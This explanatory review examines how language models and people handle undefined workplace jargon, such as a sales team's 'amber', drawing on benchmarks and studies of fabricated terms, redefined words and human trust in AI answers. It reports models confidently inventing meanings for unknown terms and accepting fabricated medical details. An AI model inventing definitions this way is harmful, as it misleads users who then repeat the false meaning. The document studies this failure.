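The criticism is fair but barely changes the ranking. If the 6% moved up to the middle category, DeepSeek's average would rise from 0.43 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, while Anthropic's would stay at about 1.36. There is also a good case for the strict grading, as Orbis acknowledges, because a user may act on the answer and forget the warning. A colleague could easily copy the definition of "Fiduciary Intensity" into a slide and leave out the warning before it.

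The bigger limitation is that BullshitBench does not test workplace jargon. A model can reject an incoherent question because it knows the real terms well enough to see that they don't fit together. "Harlow is amber, call before month end" is coherent, so a model would be wrong to call it nonsense. A model could score 100% on BullshitBench and still write that Harlow is dissatisfied without having been told what "amber" means.

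### A made-up term in a patient's notes

In both of those benchmarks, the user asks directly about the strange term or idea. Office jargon more often appears in passing, in a document that someone wants summarised or interpreted. In the closest experiment, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave chatbots fictional patient cases that each contained one fabricated disease, symptom or test. They ran the cases once without guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

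Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that, without the caution, the six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82.7% of the 300 cases. The caution reduced the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices less random, had no real effect.

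The one-sentence warning is well worth adding because it removes a third of the errors, but with it the average model still accepted the made-up detail in more than 40% of cases. For office use, the warning would need different wording. The sales notes are accurate but may use terms they do not define, so a warning about undefined terms would be better than one about inaccuracies. Omar and colleagues did not test that wording.

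Their scoring was lenient in counting an answer as a success if it simply left out the made-up detail. That is reasonable when the detail is false, but a summary of real notes that left out "amber" without saying so would lose what the sales team wanted to pass on.

The six models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to explain terms that do not exist. But in February 2026, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* described a study of nine leading models, which could still repeat false medical claims that researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes.

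High rates on such tests do not mean that models are wrong this often in normal use. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained something fabricated. Nearly 90% of the responses included at least one hallucination, counting every citation the researchers could not verify. The researchers classified only 13% of responses as containing an error that could change a patient's treatment. They describe their questions as a stress test, not a sample of what clinicians ask. PhantomBench and BullshitBench are also stress tests, and their rates measure how models respond to made-up terms or incoherent questions, not how often models encounter them at work.

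### How much the wording matters

Jung and Gonen asked the same models about the same concepts in different ways. Asking what something means, instead of whether it exists, roughly doubled the hallucination rate in the six core models. For terms alone, the rate rose more than sixfold in Gemini 3.6 Flash and about thirteenfold in GPT-OSS 20B at low effort.

Failure rates also depend on what a question asks about a term, not only on whether it presumes the term is real. "When did the term originate?" and "What does it mean?" presume this equally, but the core models failed on about 22% of the date questions and 33.4% of the meaning questions. Across the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B failed on only 1.4% of the date questions, compared with 10.0% of the questions asking whether the concept existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place limits what a model can plausibly write, while a definition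 leaves much more room. Questions about a term's uses, word history or related concepts also leave a lot of room, and they produced higher failure rates than questions about dates and places. The scoring may widen the gap a little, since "this term has no particular date of origin" counts as abstaining even though it implies the term is real.

Tests of coding models also show that wording matters. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that relied on things that do not exist. The models complied with 94% of requests involving a nonexistent package from npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, and 33% of those involving nonexistent Java functions. When the request had a visible flaw, such as a misspelled version of a real package name, the rate was only 14%. Across the whole test, models fabricated least when the request was phrased as a casual question (44%) or a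 question from a learner (43%).

The request "Summarise these notes" has most of the features associated with high rates of invented explanations. It implies that every term in the notes is real, it leaves the model free to word the explanation, and it contains nothing that looks like a mistake. Asking the model whether it recognises a term would probably produce fewer inventions, but answering "no such term exists" would also be wrong if the term is a genuine code name.

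## How do models handle familiar words with a special local meaning?

Tests with made-up terms show whether a model will say that a word is unfamiliar. They reveal little about how it handles a familiar word, like "amber", that has a special meaning for the sales team. Wu and Xiao tested models on familiar words that a document had redefined, but withheld the definition. The models made far more mistakes than on words with their usual meaning, and the signals that might have exposed those mistakes barely worked.

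### The "Trademarks" clause

One of their examples is a distribution agreement with a clause that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of "the Trademarks". If the distributor spots another company using a confusingly similar name, an ordinary reading of the clause would require a report. But the agreement defines Trademarks elsewhere as only the names listed in Exhibit A, and the similar name is not listed, so the duty does not apply. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

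A lawyer would at least take the capital T as a sign that the term is defined somewhere, but sales notes that describe a client as "amber" contain no such sign.

Wu and Xiao built four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. For the most controlled set, they made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, they sorted the terms into common words with a new meaning, invented words, and common words with their usual meaning. The other sets came from real commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency without a central operator. Each question was about something that followed from a definition, such as whether a distributor had to report a name. Each model answered with and without the definition.

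The best current models can apply a definition when they have one. On 1,244 human-written questions that each gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave well-known physical constants and units new values, and found that older models often kept using the values they had memorised. Larger models did worse and showed more false confidence. The GPT results suggest that this problem is now much smaller, at least for words. When those two models get a word wrong without a definition, the most likely reason is therefore that the definition is missing.

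### Better models, much the same mistakes

These were the error rates on 456 questions from the made-up vocabularies, in percent, when the models did not see the definition:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Giving a common word a new meaning added about 30 points to both models' error rates compared with the bottom row, which gives an idea of how hard the questions themselves were. Rarity can't explain this, because the invented words were the rarest and caused fewer errors. One interpretation is that models use a familiar word's usual meaning, which fits the sentence but leads to the wrong option. With an invented word, they have to work from the surrounding sentences, which often contain enough to pick the right option. The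 results fit this interpretation, but the experiment recorded only answers.

GPT-6 Astra is the stronger model, but its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Flash was smallest on redefined common words, where it made 57 errors against 69. It made 6 against 21 on words with their usual meaning, and 20 against 40 on invented words. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, a better model mostly knows more about the world and reasons better about it, and neither helps much when a trading desk has privately given a word a new meaning.

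Errors were less common in the real contracts. Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6 Terra would get 13.2% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definition. Contracts often narrow a word's ordinary meaning instead of replacing it, as with "Trademarks", so the ordinary reading often gives the right answer. "Amber" is probably closer to the made-up vocabularies, because nothing about the colour suggests a contract with less than 60 days to run.

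### Asking again

A manager who doubts the summary of the sales notes might ask the model again, but it may repeat the same mistake. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions from the made-up vocabularies, and its first answer was wrong on 229 of them. They then asked each question ten more times, with settings that let the model's answers vary. On 93 of the 229 (41%), it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and Wu and Xiao call these stable errors. Taking the majority answer of the ten corrected only 38% of the original errors, and 35% of those on redefined common words.

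On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were correct. The first answer should have been the model's most likely one, so this result suggests that the two runs differed in some way. If they did, the 41% may understate how stable the errors are.

Even an imperfect warning signal could help if wrong answers tended to vary more than correct ones or came with lower stated confidence. Wu and Xiao measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect signal would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. On redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.557. The model's stated confidence scored 0.463, so it was, if anything, slightly more confident when wrong, though the difference from chance is within the margin of error.

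Stated confidence did better on invented words, at 0.715. The model's doubt seems to depend partly on whether a word looks unfamiliar. A redefined word looks familiar, unlike "FZ".

Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, the score separated Jev's right answers from its wrong ones only modestly well, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.66 on three of the question sets. With definitions, the AUROCs rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. The comparison is not exact, because the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, but it suggests that a confidence score can work well when a model has the facts it needs and still fail to show that a fact is missing.

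Models also repeat errors on questions that don't involve redefined words. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all fifteen of its extra answers. A method that looks for disagreement between answers did no better than chance at catching them, almost by definition, since the answers agreed. More worryingly, methods based on the model's word probabilities or internal activity also did worse on these errors than on others. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied from one answer to the next, but they didn't make fewer of the repeated ones.

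Both studies used older models and questions with public answers, but they make it more believable that the stable errors in Wu and Xiao's test come from a general weakness of repeated sampling and not a quirk of their questions. Having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers differ would miss all of these errors.

### Asking a different model

The manager could also put the notes into a chatbot from another company, but this may not help much, because models tend to misunderstand the same words. In the made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%.

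Tan and colleagues found far less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Their test was much stricter, since Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer by the other model. The questions also differed. In trivia and science, each model has its own gaps, so another may answer correctly.

In other tests, models shared many more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, so better models may not catch one another's mistakes.

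Different models' guesses about a word like "amber" seem likely to overlap a lot, because every general model has learned roughly the same everyday English and none has seen the onboarding page. If two chatbots both write that Harlow is dissatisfied, their agreement is weak evidence that the team meant that.

### What a definition repairs

Supplying the definition fixed most of the errors, but only if it came from the source. Wu and Xiao compared three versions. The first was the source definition in its original wording. They also had a model write a short explanation from the source, and had the answering model write its own gloss, knowing the general subject but without seeing the source. These were the accuracy rates, in percent, for DeepSeek's models:

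| Questions | No definition | Source definition | Explanation written from the source | Model's own gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabularies (761) | 69.9 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 70.8 |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | 65.7 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 61.6 |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |

On the made-up vocabularies, supplying the source definition fixed 209 errors and introduced 6. Supplying the model's own definition fixed 86 and introduced 79, a net reduction of only 7. A user who asks a model to explain the jargon before summarising a document may therefore gain very little. Doing so also creates a written definition that other people can copy.

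Some of the gain from the source definition may come from how the test was written. In many questions, the correct option shared words with the definition, so a model could have picked it by matching words without understanding them. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions without this overlap, and the main result held. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source definition and fell from 61.7% to 54.4% with the model's own gloss.

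The explanations written from the source did almost as well as the original wording on the made-up vocabularies but much worse on Reddit, where they changed 58 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 9 for the original wording. People and models that maintain glossaries often tidy up definitions, and this result is some reason to keep the original wording instead. However, the model that wrote the Reddit questions had seen the original entries, which may have given the original wording an advantage.

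Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. On 1,500 contract questions, providing the contract's own definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 of the original 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. One reason is that legal definitions often depend on text elsewhere. "The names in Exhibit A" is no help without the exhibit, which Wu and Xiao found had been redacted in one case. Some of the questions were also faulty. In a separate test of 671 contract questions built around the definitions themselves, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2%. How much a definition helps depends heavily on whether it contains everything the question needs, as the 60-day rule for "amber" seems to.

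A model can stop following a definition later in a text, even if the definition is complete. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The model then tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". But after one more sentence that used "mouse" in its normal sense, it preferred "mouse" again. A sentence that used "letter" in its everyday sense weakened the instruction's effect without reversing it. Swapping unrelated words is a strange task, and GPT-6 Astra might well do better. Still, long documents often use a word in both its local and everyday senses, and a definition on the first page may have less effect by the twentieth.

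### Finding the definition

Retrieval often misses the definition. Wu and Xiao tested three search methods on the contracts, each supplying eight passages per question. Those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

This is probably because search software looks for text that resembles the question. A question about reporting a similar name resembles the reporting clause much more than it does a list of definitions. The sales team's files would have the same problem. The weekly notes mention amber clients repeatedly, but the onboarding page explains the word once, so a search for "amber" could easily return eight passages that use the word and none that defines it.

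Adding the definition of every defined term that the software detected raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2% on 1,200 contract questions. Wu and Xiao tried to make a model rely more heavily on the passages it already had by using contrastive decoding, which favours words that the supplied text makes more likely, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This method cannot supply a definition that is missing from the passages.

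### How far to trust the numbers

Language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and some contain errors. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the answer key for 18 questions from the made-up vocabularies, 13 from the contracts, 5 from the exchange documentation and 3 from Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, most chosen because the two models had disagreed. Of these, 10 had keys that the source supported, 14 were invalid or lacked support, and 3 were borderline. Even the "Trademarks" answer is debatable, because under trademark law a confusingly similar name can infringe a listed one.

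That sample was weighted towards doubtful questions, so it doesn't show how many of the rest are faulty. Removing the 14 faulty questions left the count of 93 stable errors unchanged. The results for the made-up vocabularies look solid, the contract results somewhat less so, and the Reddit and exchange figures are best read as rough support. Wu and Xiao also treat those two sets as exploratory.

A bigger difference between this test and office life is that the models had to pick an option. They could not say the word was undefined, ask what it meant, or look it up. In a free-form summary, a model might also have copied "amber" without explaining it, which would be harmless.

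The error rates also don't show how often missing definitions cause trouble in ordinary use, because Wu and Xiao wrote the questions to depend on the definitions. On two existing contract benchmarks, adding definitions improved scores by at most 1.1 points. Most questions about a contract don't depend on the exact scope of a defined term. Most lines in a set of sales notes probably don't either, though "Harlow is amber" does.

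### Can a model check a definition?

A colleague who doubts the definition on the slide might ask a model whether it is right. The test of standard software terms by Ejaz and colleagues gives an idea of what the answer is worth. They made a false version of each of 4,618 definitions, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with related ones, and asked models to judge both versions. These were the results, in percent:

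| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones, so its rejections are weak evidence that a definition is false. Across correct and false definitions, the models were right between 56% and 69% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

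Ejaz and colleagues had expected models to recognise correct definitions from their training and to be too lenient with false ones. When they read a sample of the models' explanations, they found that most models had instead rejected correct definitions for faults that weren't there. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, by contrast, made mostly accurate criticisms, but it applied stricter requirements than the standard does.

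The published prompt has a space for the definition but no separate one for the term. If the prompt did not always identify the term, that could explain some of the rejections. The researchers also tried only one wording, and the question "Is this technical definition correct?" may encourage models to look for errors.

The models had more trouble with deleted phrases than with replaced words. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a phrase missing. Of the 69 false definitions that every model accepted, 62 had a phrase missing.

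The definition of "standby redundancy" shows why. The term refers to spare parts of a system that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The researchers deleted those last four words. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the shortened version, and so did GPT-5.2 with reasoning. GPT-5.2's explanation still described the spare as starting up when the primary element fails. It had filled in the missing phrase from its own knowledge and approved the text as though the phrase were there.

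The models' response is understandable, since most engineers would fill in "primary" as they read, and it's debatable whether the shorter definition is false at all. But filling gaps this way is only safe when the reader's background knowledge is right. Suppose the slide defines amber as "the contract is coming to an end". This sounds complete, and a model could easily approve it, but it leaves out the 60 days that decide which clients count. A model could in principle detect what the software definition lacks by comparing it with the standard one, but there is no standard definition to compare with the sales team's.

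### Specialist models and official glossaries

Training a model further on a field's language does not necessarily help it handle that field's jargon. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* compared a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a version trained further on medical text. Asked to pick a term's definition from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Asked whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, the general model got 58.8% right and the medical one 53.1%, when guessing would give 50%.

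The two models made opposite mistakes on that second task. In the 368 cases where only the medical model was wrong, it had called an ordinary word, such as "tablet", jargon 367 times. In the 197 cases where only the general model was wrong, it had missed a piece of jargon 196 times. Some of these were everyday words with a clinical meaning, the medical equivalent of "amber". For a company, the medical model's mistake would be less harmful, since it leads to needless checking instead of a missed definition. But people will soon ignore warnings from a model that flags "tablet" as jargon. The medical model was also overconfident. The comparison covers only one pair of small models and can't show that medical training caused the difference, but *PhantomBench* also found mixed results for specialist models on made-up terms.

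A public glossary doesn't ensure that models use its definitions. Heiman (2025), in *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions*, asked three small models to define 300 terms from the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the models' definitions averaged 0.57 to 0.59 when compared with the official ones, and 0.96 or higher when compared with their own repeated answers. A low score doesn't prove that a definition is wrong, since a good one can be worded differently. But the everyday words "leakage" and "poverty" scored among the lowest for all three models. In climate policy, leakage usually means that cutting emissions in one place raises them somewhere else.

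Heiman also told one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow the IPCC glossary. Its average rose only from 0.57 to 0.60. The model had probably seen the glossary in training, but the instruction did not give it the text. Heiman recommends putting the exact definitions in the prompt.

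## Why do people at work accept and reuse terms they cannot check?

A model given only the weekly notes cannot check what the sales team means by "amber", but the colleague preparing the quarterly review can, with one message to the team. The colleague will send it only if they suspect the definition might be wrong and are willing to ask. Experiments on how people read jargon and judge AI answers suggest that people often don't suspect an error and are often unwilling to ask. These experiments did not test invented definitions of workplace terms, so they are only indirect evidence about cases like "amber".

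### Why people don't ask

Unfamiliar jargon can discourage questions. *Workplace Jargon Hurts Employee Morale, Collaboration, Study Finds* (Hamilton, 2025) describes an experiment by Olivia Bullock and Tiffany Bisbey, who asked nearly 2,000 people to imagine being new employees reading emailed instructions. Half read an email with terms such as "intranets" and "EFT" payments (electronic funds transfers), and the rest read a version in plainer language. Those who read the jargon found the message harder to process, felt less confident, and were less willing to ask for information or share it with colleagues.

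Bullock says that the jargon made people feel bad about themselves as well as the message. People who blame their own ignorance may well prefer not to reveal it. But older participants, despite having more trouble with the jargon, were more likely than younger ones to say they would ask about it.

*Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency* (2025) measured what people intended to do in an imaginary job. A real employee might find it easier to ask questions if a friendly colleague sits at the next desk, or harder if the boss is impatient. Hamilton gives no effect sizes, so the results are evidence that jargon discourages questions, but they don't show how much.

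The experiment also concerns jargon that readers notice. Someone who sees "EFT" for the first time knows that they don't understand it, but someone who reads that three clients are "amber, meaning that they are dissatisfied and may leave" doesn't feel that anything is missing, because the sentence includes an explanation. Bullock (2019) draws on earlier psychology research to argue that text which is easy to process gives people a sense of knowing, which makes them less motivated to look for more information.

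If that is right, an invented definition can do more harm than an unexplained term. A reader of the original notes who didn't know "amber" had a reason to ask what it meant, and the summary removed that reason by supplying a definition. This is an inference from a general theory, but it fits what communication researcher Hillary Shulman told Ohio State University, as quoted in Social Science Space's *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020). She said that when her team used more colloquial language about subjects such as immigration policy, people reported understanding the information better and being more confident in their opinions. These are self-reports, and plain wording would presumably make people just as confident if the information were wrong.

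### Why people use jargon anyway

National Geographic's *Synergy?* cites a survey of more than 8,000 professionals in eight countries, in which 58% said their colleagues overuse jargon. Jargon persists partly because it works very well for the people who share it.

Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, watched jargon develop in 93 online teams of five strangers. In each round, every member saw a different set of abstract shapes, and the team had to work out by text chat which shape they all had. The typical team sent about 100 messages and took nine minutes in the first round, but needed only about 35 messages and little more than a minute by the fifteenth. Long descriptions had shrunk to lists such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". The researchers measured jargon by the proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives in a team's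 messages, and found that a shared language improved accuracy more in teams where this proportion was higher.

That is a rough measure of jargon, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. Only about a fifth of the teams reached the fifteenth round, so the first and last figures describe partly different teams. Still, the benefit is easy to believe. The labels worked because everyone on the team was there when they came into use. An outsider would have struggled, because different teams used "triangle" for different shapes. The manager who receives the sales team's notes is in the same position.

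Jargon can also help people look like they belong. Columbia Business School describes nine studies by Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky. Two examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and theses, and found that those from lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms. That pattern could have many causes, so the researchers also ran experiments.

*People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment in which business students chose between two descriptions of a start-up for a pitching competition. One was full of phrases like "obtain a first mover advantage", and the other made the same points in plain English. Among students who believed they were competing against graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who believed their rivals were undergraduates. In a later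 experiment, people who imagined themselves in a low-status role again preferred jargon and reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them.

Together with Bullock and Bisbey's results, this suggests that a new employee may have one motive to use "amber" in a report and another not to ask what it means. Neither set of experiments tested the two motives together. The business students could see the plain version next to the jargon, so their choices don't show whether people will use a term they don't understand in order to fit in.

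Warren also points out that the studies don't settle whether jargon impresses anyone. It may depend on who is speaking. Brown says that in the team's other research, people were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when they came from someone of low status. If so, readers may be less likely to question a definition of "amber" on a director's slide than in a trainee's email, even if neither the director nor the trainee has checked it.

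### Being impressed by empty sentences

Some people are also more easily impressed by business language than others. Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, developed the Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale, in which "bullshit" means language that uses buzzwords to sound insightful but says very little. According to CXM's *Ignorance Is Bliss for Employees Who Buy into Corporate Jargon*, the scale measures how far people see such language as insightful or "business savvy". Participants rated a mix of empty statements and genuine quotes from business leaders on a five-point scale. Littrell told New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) that an algorithm generated the empty statements, using structures that made them sound like real speech.

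The research consisted of four studies with just over 1,000 participants, whom The Washington Times (2026) describes as workers in the United States and Canada. People who were more impressed by the empty statements tended to score lower on tests of analytic thinking, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and workplace decision-making.

These are correlations, so they cannot show that a taste for empty language causes bad decisions. Weaker reasoning or a habit of rushing through questionnaires could lead to both. The correlations also do not show that teaching people to spot empty language would improve their decisions.

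The scale also has limited relevance to invented definitions. Littrell distinguishes corporate bullshit from real jargon, which every workplace has and which can be useful. "Harlow is amber", for example, has an exact meaning for the sales team. The invented definition, "dissatisfied and may leave", is wrong but clear, so an analytic reader who can see through "growth hacking" will find nothing empty in it. Such a reader might do better with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", ChatGPT's expansion of PGGB, because it is hard to see what the phrase could refer to.

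### How people judge an AI's answer

Research on whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones is a better guide to the "amber" slide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

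People who read the models' ordinary explanations were not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful was missing from their explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging answers on it.

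People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may partly reflect the test, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overrated it. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones, since that depends much less on how many answers were wrong overall.

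In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

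The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may explain themselves differently. But the effect of length may outlast these models, because it depends mainly on readers. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added no information. Wrong meanings often come with long explanations. The system that misread "BVI noise" went on to discuss the physics, and each additional sentence may have made the answer more convincing.

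Hedging helped people judge answers better than length did. When an explanation began with "I am not sure", people gave lower estimates that the answer was right, and "I am somewhat sure" had a smaller effect. The researchers then simulated a system that hedges when its internal confidence is low, by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

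Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They knew little about the subjects and went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is not much use to people who have no other source to consult. Office workers can ask the team that uses the term, so a hedge such as "the notes do not define amber" could do more good at work than it did in the experiment.

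The remedy also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Wu and Xiao's results cast doubt on this for familiar words with a local meaning. A model whose wording accurately reflected its confidence could still write, without a hedge, that Harlow is dissatisfied.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

People who accept a chatbot's wording may start using it themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 737,000 hours of podcast conversation, screened to exclude scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The researchers estimated how common these words would have been without ChatGPT to judge whether it caused the increase.

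They also ran an experiment in which 496 people had a brief conversation with a chatbot. Participants began to use its words, and still did so after an unrelated task meant to distract them. This is good evidence that people absorb vocabulary from chatbots, but weaker evidence that they absorb definitions, since "delve" means the same thing to everyone and is safe to repeat. If people do absorb explanations the same way, the colleague who read that amber clients are dissatisfied might say so in a meeting without remembering where the idea came from.

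Office workers have also noticed AI changing how they talk, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Lenta.ru's *Офисные работники заговорили на языке ИИ* (2026). The founder of a Stockholm venture capital firm described starting meetings with the kind of contrast that chatbots often use. Tech Times' *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We just sound like bots." A consultant in New York said the clipped style people use for prompts, which the report calls "caveman language", was creeping into conversations with colleagues and clients.

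These anecdotes come from people who were already thinking about AI's influence, so they don't show how common the habit is. The clipped style might matter more for jargon than the borrowed phrases. Work messages already leave out most definitions, and people who write to each other the way they write to a chatbot may leave out even more.

### Does AI make workplace language harder to understand?

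Experts who say that AI is spreading corporate jargon are mostly offering informed opinions. *AI could make corporate jargon everyone's problem* (Chandler, 2026) quotes Ian McCarthy of Simon Fraser University, who says there is "some emerging evidence" that AI is making language more uniform and corporate-sounding. McCarthy argues that models learn from jargon-heavy business writing and make it easier to produce more, which may then become training data for later models. Littrell calls an increase in jargon a definite possibility but acknowledges the lack of research. Chandler also cites an estimate by Pangram that AI generated nearly half of all LinkedIn posts, but those posts are public, and people may write quite differently to their own teams.

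There is solid evidence that AI makes writing more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting reduced the variation in their complexity by 21% to 50%. The texts became more alike, not necessarily harder to read or fuller of jargon. Uniform style could still make an invented definition easier to accept, because a clumsy sentence can reveal that its writer doesn't know the subject, and a model will usually smooth it out.

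Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting kept the core content of the texts. But Jaques (2026) reports in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. The two findings may be compatible, because an edit can keep a text's main points and still shift the writer's position or the scope of a word. Jaques's finding matters more for someone polishing a report that contains local terms. If a model replaces "amber clients" with "at-risk clients" because it reads better, later readers won't see the original term and so can't look it up.

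Models may also produce obscure phrases of their own. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared chats, coding sessions and essays from recent models with film and television subtitles, posts on a question-and-answer site, and student essays. They looked for features that earlier research has linked to difficulty in reading, including rare word combinations, strings of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, and verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it". All nine newer models used more rare word combinations than people did, and most used more strings of nouns.

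The researchers also had software translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back, to see whether the same content could be worded more plainly. Most of the difficult features became less common. Machine translation tends to make unusual wording more ordinary, whoever wrote it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change, because text from the older Llama models changed much less.

One example comes from a coding session in which Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so a programmer could probably work out that the tests failed on the old code. But a manager might read the sentence as a warning about the new code. The model used the odd phrase four times in that conversation, and such repetition can make a phrase look like an established term. Colleagues could then look for the definition of an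 expression that no team ever agreed on.

Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers and short text but doesn't reward being understood. To test this, they trained a small model to write sentences from structured data and penalised it for length. It learned to drop optional words such as "that", even in some constructions it had not practised. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that it explains why the commercial models write as they do.

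The study measured wording but did not test whether readers understood it, and none of its comparison texts came from offices. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. The difference was clear in only eight of them, but it suggests that a newer model need not be harder to read.

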